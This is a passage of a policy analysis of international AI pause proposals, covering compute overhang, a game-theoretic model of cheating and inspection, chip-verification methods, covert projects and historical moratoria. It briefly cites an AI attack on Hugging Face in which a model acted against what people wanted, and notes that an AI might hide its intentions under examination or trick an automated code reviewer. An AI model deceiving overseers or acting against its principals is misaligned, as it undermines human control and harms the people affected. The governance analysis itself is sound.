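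Plan A's pause would end once there was very high confidence in alignment, but the plan has no formal test for that confidence. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes constant negotiation and compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated every day although their governments distrusted each other. Such a process could adapt to new evidence faster than a written clause could. But neither the public nor a smaller country could easily tell how close the pause was to ending, or whether the two negotiating governments had relaxed it for good reasons.

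| Proposal | What would allow development to resume | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Conditions that a new organisation writes during the pause | The parties | The agreement ends after five years, unless they extend it by two |
| Scher and colleagues | A list of possible conditions, none of them binding | The United States and China, by consensus | The restrictions continue |
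| PauseAI | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control | An international agency, with a possible veto by countries | The pause continues |
| Plan A | Very high confidence in alignment | The United States and China, raising the limit together | The pause can continue indefinitely |

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose the largest training run would normally grow fourfold each year, and governments freeze its size for two years. If growth then resumed at its old rate, progress would stay two years behind, and a year after the pause the largest run would be four times the frozen size instead of 64 times. But if companies had kept buying chips during the pause, they could jump to 16 times the frozen size as soon as it ended. That would erase the delay and replace two years of gradual growth with one sudden leap.

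AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies which of these outcomes would occur as one of the main uncertainties. The result would probably fall between them. Customers would still need chips to run existing models, but investors would have less reason to pay for huge new data centres if nobody could use them for training. A leap would be dangerous for society as well as for alignment researchers because, as Carlsmith notes, people would not have had time to adapt to the accumulated progress.

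Governments could avoid much of the leap by raising the cap gradually, as Finke proposes. This works only if the pause ends as planned. If the agreement collapsed, every developer could use its whole stock of chips at once.

### The dry tinder in Plan A

Plan A would deliberately increase this risk, because it relies on expanding data centres to make safer progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with buildings of dry tinder.

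By his reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would therefore take two weeks if the pause collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to.

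How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an ordinary race was 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

In the Forethought discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that more chips cannot speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, researchers have to wait a week however many chips they own. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of a year-long explosion and extra chips make the rest 600 times as fast. The explosion would then take about five weeks, whereas it would take less than a day if chips sped up everything. If waiting took up only a hundredth of the year, the explosion would take about four days. Davidson's most extreme figures are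 therefore probably too high, but even five weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Kokotajlo accepts that without this, rivals might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. Davidson doubts that governments would do this. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start an exchange that would destroy both. The same reluctance would undermine Plan A, which needs a government to destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it will lose its own.

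If the United States broke the deal and China did nothing, both countries would keep their data centres. If China retaliated, it would suffer enormous economic losses and probably fall further behind. By 2040 in the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the older chips that both countries keep in storage, beyond the reach of any attack. American developers could also have copied their models and methods to a safe place before the attack.

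Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the country that broke the deal could soon replace its data centres. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, and people would have to trust AI with the decision before they had solved alignment.

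Davidson's main alternative is to stop building chip factories and data centres, and to let capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be less computing power available to drive rapid AI progress. Governments could also change course more easily, since they could add data centres later but would be very reluctant to demolish ones that people had come to depend on. But better software is easier to steal or hide than a data centre. It may also produce models that reason in ways people cannot read, while larger models of the present kind can write out their reasoning in words. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

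Thomas Larsen, who led *AI 2040*, says that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious enough threat to justify hurrying, inspectors can verify what the data centres are doing, and governments can reliably destroy them. Davidson's argument casts the most doubt on the last condition. If governments can't reliably destroy the data centres, a slower build-up or the full freeze that Scher and colleagues propose would leave less computing power available for AI development if the pause collapsed.

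A collapse might also change which country was ahead. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute and have access to all published research. Davidson fears China might then win a renewed race, but he still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of China winning.

### Whether a temporary pause would become permanent

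Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate on pausing, divided past moratoria into two groups. Scientists and governments soon lifted some, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting bans, including those on nuclear tests above ground and on human cloning. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose an indefinite pause on AI, which he defined as legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end.

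He described three ways this could happen. Governments might pass an open-ended ban. They might set rules so strict that nobody could meet them, as he thought had happened to nuclear power in the United States. Or they might keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear reactors, which became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power.

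An overhang would make repeated extensions more likely. The longer a pause lasted, the larger the leap people would expect at the end and the more reluctant they would be to allow it, so each extension would make the next easier to justify.

Barnett also thought a long pause would need an intrusive world government. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though most would benefit, because a country that sets low taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. As training became cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more people, so he doubted a pause could last beyond a few decades without something like a global police state. The distrust and corruption this caused might outlast the pause.

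His two groups show that either outcome is possible, but they are too few and too different to give a reliable probability for AI. The German example is also weaker than it looks, because the decision after Fukushima largely restored an earlier policy. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it postponed the closures only in 2010.

Companies, investors and armed forces would also push much harder to resume AI development than anyone has pushed for human cloning. OpenAI's second halt of 2026 was over by 1 October, within weeks of starting, though a company can reverse its own decision far more easily than governments can repeal a treaty. The temptation to defect, which leads Barnett to expect a police state, is also a reason to expect many pauses to collapse early.

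PauseAI suggests stating in advance what would end a pause, but this would help only if developers could meet that condition. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove a new system safe within decades, since an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. If he is right, requiring proof would amount to an indefinite ban. A lower standard of evidence would make the pause more likely to end, but it would mean accepting some risk.

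Supporters of a long halt may reply that a permanent pause is not the worst outcome. Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He saw GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality as a hopeful sign. The attack on Hugging Face has since made that sign less reassuring, because a model can understand what people want and still act against it.

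Governments that wanted to avoid both an endless pause and a sudden leap could raise the cap in small steps, starting while the overhang was still small. They would have to accept that each step might be a mistake, and be able to lower the cap again before anyone trained a dangerous model.

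## Who would have to take part, and how cheating would be caught

A pause gains time only until somebody outside it catches up with the developers inside. If more developers join, the strongest outsider is further behind and the pause can last longer. But the members then include rivals who distrust one another and will want proof that nobody is cheating.

### From one company to the whole world

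| Who pauses | Who catches up first | Likely time before they do |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Its American competitors | A few months |
| Every American company | Chinese developers | About 6 to 12 months |
| The United States and China | Developers in other countries | Perhaps two years |
| Nearly every country | Covert projects | Over ten years on Plan A's estimate, less if training methods improve quickly |

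If Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American companies is right, a leading company that paused for six months would probably lose its lead. A company can pause for a few weeks to fix a security flaw, as OpenAI did, but not for long enough to solve alignment.

If every American company stopped, their lead over China would limit how long they could pause. The range in the table covers the estimates from Amodei and in the draft treaty. Congress would probably have to order such a pause, because antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to arrange one themselves. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too.

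The two-year figure for a joint American and Chinese pause also comes from the people who wrote the draft treaty. Some of the other countries matter more for their part in making chips than for their own AI research. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project would start with the United States and China, then bring in every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would each use their place in that supply chain to bargain for security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions.

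### Why estimates of the American lead differ

Benchmark results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggest that there is hardly any lead in some skills, while Amodei's estimate allows for a lead of up to a year. Both could be right, because benchmarks cover a limited range of skills and outsiders can run them only on models they have access to. Anthropic is now holding back the general release of new frontier models, so public scores may understate how far ahead it is.

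The gap looks far larger when measured in chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a forecast that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year. Those chips would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity Huawei's American competitors produce. But Chinese developers also use American chips, some of them smuggled. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), news reports suggest that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024.

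A lead measured in months usually means how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. For a pause, it is more useful to know how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped today.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan, whose work on safety research and the chance of catastrophe appeared earlier, also models a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done:

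Follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn from, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If its own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

In this formula, u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower with a u of 3.9 gets about 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion. If it is six months behind, it closes roughly 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months of the halt and needs another six months to close the rest. A follower that was also six months behind but had kept pace entirely through its own research would not slow down and would catch up in six months.

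In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up as models improve, a follower six months behind again needs 12 months to catch up, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated how much diffusion would reconcile two figures proposed by the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12. In the simpler version, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

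A leader could try to lengthen the 12 months. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example by guarding research methods better, would add 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the aim of chip controls, would add 1.3 months. Plan A's research transparency would speed up diffusion, so transparency is a poor policy for a country that pauses alone.

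National rules can backfire while a rival races. In Gan's example, a full-speed race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader's programme safer but raises the overall chance to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets a follower with less knowledge of safety catch up. The chance falls to 41 per cent under a rule that spreads the delay more evenly, with the leader using 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety throughout.

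A 12-month pause lowers the chance to 29 per cent if the leader stops alone and to 27 per cent if both countries stop. A joint pause therefore adds little in the first year, but it can last longer. A leader that stopped alone would lose first place after 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months would lower the chance to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the top human experts also ends the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the chance after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

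### When an agreement is worth keeping

Two countries can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each country the same values for four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances, and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

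Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheating country gets a race worth 1.0 instead of a victory worth 3.2. With a chance c of timely discovery, cheating is worth:

c × 1.0 + (1 − c) × 3.2

Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and cheating is worth no more than that when c, the chance that inspectors find a breach, is at least 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter a breach without being certain to find it.

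They have to find it within the response window, w, which here is the time the follower needs to reach the halted leader, less any time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at a rate of m per month, and that monitoring costs each country 27m. A 32 per cent chance of discovery within w months requires an m of 0.383/w, so the cost is 27 × 0.383/w, or about 10.34/w. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating and won't pay more than that for monitoring. The agreement can hold only if:

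10.34/w ≤ 1.5

The response window must therefore be at least 6.89 months. It is 12 months when the pause begins, but it shrinks over time. In the model, compute doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
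|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, more monitoring could still deter a breach, but the burden on each country would outweigh the benefit of the agreement. The follower would be no closer in capability than on the first day, so a government that watched only the visible gap would not notice that the window had shrunk.

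The date moves a great deal when the terms change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never hold |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

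Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so after that date the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

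### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the values of the four outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The growth of compute and the 12 months the follower has to respond to a breach by the leader are assumptions. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive, which may not be true even on its own figures. A follower that cheated throughout the 36 months would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would then restart and still be the first to surpass the top human experts, in month 39.6.

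The dates could therefore be very inaccurate. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of compute and appears in every variation Gan tried that had a window. An agreement that also froze the supply of chips would largely avoid the problem.

An agreement would be harder to sustain between near equals. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost. If the two countries were equal in both compute and capability, whether an agreement could hold would depend on how large a head start was decisive. If a decisive head start took 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement could hold until month 12.4, but if it took six, the agreement could never hold. These cases matter more if China is as close as some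 benchmarks suggest.

The threat to resume development must also be believable. In the main example, a country that discovered a breach would restart because racing is worth more than waiting. When Gan instead uses the full-speed race's 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so monitoring can't deter a breach. As safety research makes a race less deadly, the threat becomes believable in month 6.1, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

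Deterrence is a low standard for a danger this large, because monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still let a government that cheated anyway succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take almost eight times as much monitoring. The burden on each country would be about 6.7, more than four times its gain from cooperating.

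### Finding and counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that data centres are doing the work their owners declare, that this work obeys the rules, that the owners have declared everything their known data centres do, and that nobody is hiding other data centres.

Under Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, governments would begin by asking owners to declare their chips and then checking the answers. Most AI chips are hard to hide because they are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. Owners would move those chips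 to licensed data centres, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips went there too.

The controls would not cover phones or laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one H100 at $40,000 and explains that hundreds of ordinary chips are a poor substitute because they exchange data too slowly and have too little memory.

Public information would not be enough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but estimates that they represent only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Satellite images can help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what companies had announced, and finds inconsistencies. But an image of a building doesn't show how many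 chips are inside. Exporters can check a buyer's identity and business before a sale, but as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, this screening doesn't monitor the chips afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes the figure in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. This 80 per cent range assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the policy competently. The project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

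Whether tracing 98.5 per cent is enough depends on what the agreement requires. The scenario has the equivalent of about 280 million H100s when tracking begins, so 0.1 per cent would be 280,000. Working together at half their peak speed, these would reach the draft treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. Plan A can tolerate a hidden group of that size because legal projects have far more compute and keep advancing for several years. Under an indefinite freeze, legal developers would stand still while a covert project improved. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author concedes that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might matter under a shutdown.

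### Confirming that data centres only run existing models

Inspections need the least preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

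Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange large amounts of data to adjust the same model. Chips that run a finished model for customers can work in much smaller groups and send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. Customers would still get answers, but the owner could not efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

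Another approach is to account for how the chips' time is used. The owner records every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of them to see whether the results match. They then check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The accounting has to be precise. If 3 per cent of the time of 10,000 H100s were unexplained, that would equal 300 chips working full time. At half their peak speed, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 weeks.

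Inspectors would repeat the jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A related obstacle is the need for processors that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* looks for a way to check a cluster's declared work without them. Such a check would still leave open whether the declared work is allowed.

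Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they do.
- Devices attached to the network could compare the data passing between chips with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity.

Three other approaches rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one of the six might be enough to verify an agreement, and together they would cover one another's weaknesses. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but it would probably be possible to get around the technical ones until engineers had developed and tested them much further.

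| Task | Ready or nearly ready | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Counting known chips | Declarations, inspectors and cameras | Chips that report their own location securely |
| Ruling out large training runs | Inspectors with wide access | Network devices, sensors, and trusted sites for repeating jobs |
| Proving which model produced an answer | Secure hardware in some cloud data centres | Building it into the AI services that customers use |
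| Checking research | Whistleblowers, interviews and signed statements | Reliable automated review of code and training data |
| Finding hidden data centres | Intelligence work and whistleblowers | Methods that could find every small site |

Estimates differ on how long it would take to develop these monitoring methods. Alexander says that monitoring technology for licensed data centres could be ready in one to two years. *Beyond Training (2026)* predicts that companies could prove which model produced an answer within two to three years if regulators required it, but notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, but that most other methods needed years of research. Friedman reports that in 2026 the AI Futures Project's own assessment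 rated core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as either not started or not on track. Alexander's timetable therefore looks optimistic unless governments or companies provide much more money and staff.

The equipment may be cheap. Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the addition to the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. The risk of exposing secrets may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets. Gan's cost of monitoring does not include this risk, so a government that feared espionage might refuse inspections that are affordable in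 the model.

### Checking research

A ban on some kinds of research would be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because researchers can develop new methods with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

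The inspectors' job is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. A legal ban would also help them by discouraging most people from trying. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

He lists 28 ways to verify such a ban or make it easier to keep. For companies that admit to having the relevant skills, he favours automated tools. An AI system could read all their code and experiment records and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would keep commercial secrets private. Both sides would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the reviewing system. Inspectors could also work full time inside the companies, as US Nuclear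 Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

Scher also recommends reviewing the training methods that developers use in monitored data centres. A small hidden group might discover a better method, but it would still want a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors recognised the new method there, they could stop the run and ask where it came from. Reviewing methods would not help if the group had enough hidden chips of its own.

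Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The first safeguard would exempt from inspection the small experiments that a research ban has to cover.

### Covert projects

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because people could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find them. Governments could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Nobody knows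 how well such incentives would work against a state project, which could rely on a few loyal staff.

If intelligence suggested cheating at a particular site, inspectors would need the right to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the country can't refuse. No government has used that right, so it is uncertain whether such an inspection would work in a dispute between major powers.

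Two estimates of what a covert project could achieve differ widely because they measure different things. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats passes the frozen leader within a year, while the AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower can learn from the leader until it catches up, even though its own research yields only as much as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would. Once it is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its research runs at about 13 per cent of the pace the leader could reach at the same level. A covert project might therefore match existing systems quickly but take much longer to build something that could defeat every other country.

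A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and every expert is a potential whistleblower. If AI systems could do the research themselves, it would need only the chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project says that covert projects are far more worrying if a deal begins after AI has automated coding. He thinks it would be good to start a year before that point, and better to start earlier. If Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of AI research is right, governments may have less than two years to get the main verification methods working.

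## From a moratorium to a treaty

Inspectors need an agreement to enforce, and governments have not yet negotiated one for frontier AI. Many supporters of a pause hope it would give governments time to do so, but earlier halts have a mixed record. The nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years, yet signed a treaty only after they had started again. Biologists have twice paused dangerous experiments, and neither pause led to a treaty. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without any international halt beforehand.

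### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Public fear of fallout grew over the next few years. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop if others did. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks.

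The talks opened on 31 October 1958. After two last Soviet tests in early November, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing. They had signed no agreement; each government had announced its own moratorium and could withdraw it.

The negotiators soon got stuck on underground tests. Early in 1959, American scientists reported that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviet government feared spies and would accept only a few visits a year. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

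On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and within about two months it had carried out dozens of tests, including the most powerful in history. It must have prepared for them while the talks were going on, which the moratorium did not forbid. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Weapon designers had accumulated ideas they wanted to test, much as AI developers might accumulate chips and methods during a pause.

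The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and finished in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

The negotiators could work so quickly because they left out underground tests. Earlier that year the United States had wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered three, and neither would give way. Each country could detect most tests in the air or under water with its own instruments, so a treaty limited to those tests did not need inspectors.

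The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb the next year. Governments did not agree to ban all tests until 1996, and the ban has never entered into force.

The moratorium helped by giving scientists and diplomats time to find out which tests they could detect, and a ban on atmospheric tests had already been proposed by 1959. But the leaders did not want that treaty badly enough to agree to it until they had come close to nuclear war.

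### Two halts in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists seem to have complied, although nobody inspected their laboratories.

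About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Other countries wrote similar rules, and regulators relaxed them as the years passed without a serious accident.

The scientists had little need for a treaty, because a laboratory that waited seven months might lose a discovery to a competitor but would not cause its country to lose a war. Governments that set their own rules therefore thought they had little to fear from one another. But during the 1970s the Soviet Union built up a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, although in 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

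The second halt was narrower. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The halt ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such projects. It never covered research funded privately or by other governments, and the United States did not use the three years to negotiate an international rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

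Matthew Barnett counts both halts among the moratoria that soon ended. The two halts show that scientists and a funding agency can stop work quickly when they control it, but they are less useful as a guide to how rival governments could stop.

### A treaty without a halt

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but production for other uses continued. The 1985 Vienna Convention was a general agreement to cooperate and do research, and it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

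In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether, and every country has since joined the protocol.

Several features made this easier than a test ban. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them switch.

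Scientists could also look for cheating without anyone's permission, because CFCs spread throughout the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell. The five-year delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a covert AI project could do a great deal in that time.

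### How AI compares

| Case | Who had to agree | Ease of checking | Cost of restraint | Shared fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Three governments | High above ground, low below it | Moderate, since tests could move underground | Fallout, then nuclear war | A partial treaty, after the halt had collapsed |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists and those who funded them | Low, but few people had the skills | Low | New diseases, though nobody had seen one | National guidelines |
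| Dangerous virus research | One government | High for its own grants, low elsewhere | Low, except for a few laboratories | Laboratory accidents, with experts divided | A review of federal funding |
| Ozone layer | 24 countries and the European Community at first | High | Moderate, and lower once substitutes appeared | Skin cancer and the ozone hole | A treaty that every country joined |
| Frontier AI | The United States and China first | Moderate for large data centres, low for research | Very high | Strong among many researchers, weak in the White House | None yet |

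Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but both successful treaties covered activities that outsiders could detect without inspectors. Both also left the parties an alternative, since armies could test underground and manufacturers could sell other chemicals. A company that stops training frontier models can keep selling its existing ones, but no substitute exists for a more capable AI.

An AI treaty might be easier to reach if, like the Partial Test Ban Treaty, it banned only what governments can check. They might limit the largest training runs and leave research alone. But just as the test ban's signatories moved their nuclear tests underground, developers would probably shift their effort to better methods, and the limit would restrain AI progress less each year. Scher and colleagues restrict research in their draft treaty to prevent this, but that makes the agreement much harder to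 verify.

A lack of fear may be an even bigger obstacle. By 1963 scientists had found radioactive strontium from fallout in children's teeth, and the ozone hole appeared in measurements that anyone could repeat. The attack on Hugging Face was also real, but it did little damage, and the catastrophe that supporters of a pause fear is still a forecast. Leaders who do not believe the forecast will not give up much to prevent the catastrophe.

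### Talks at the United Nations

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face attack. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI.

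The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

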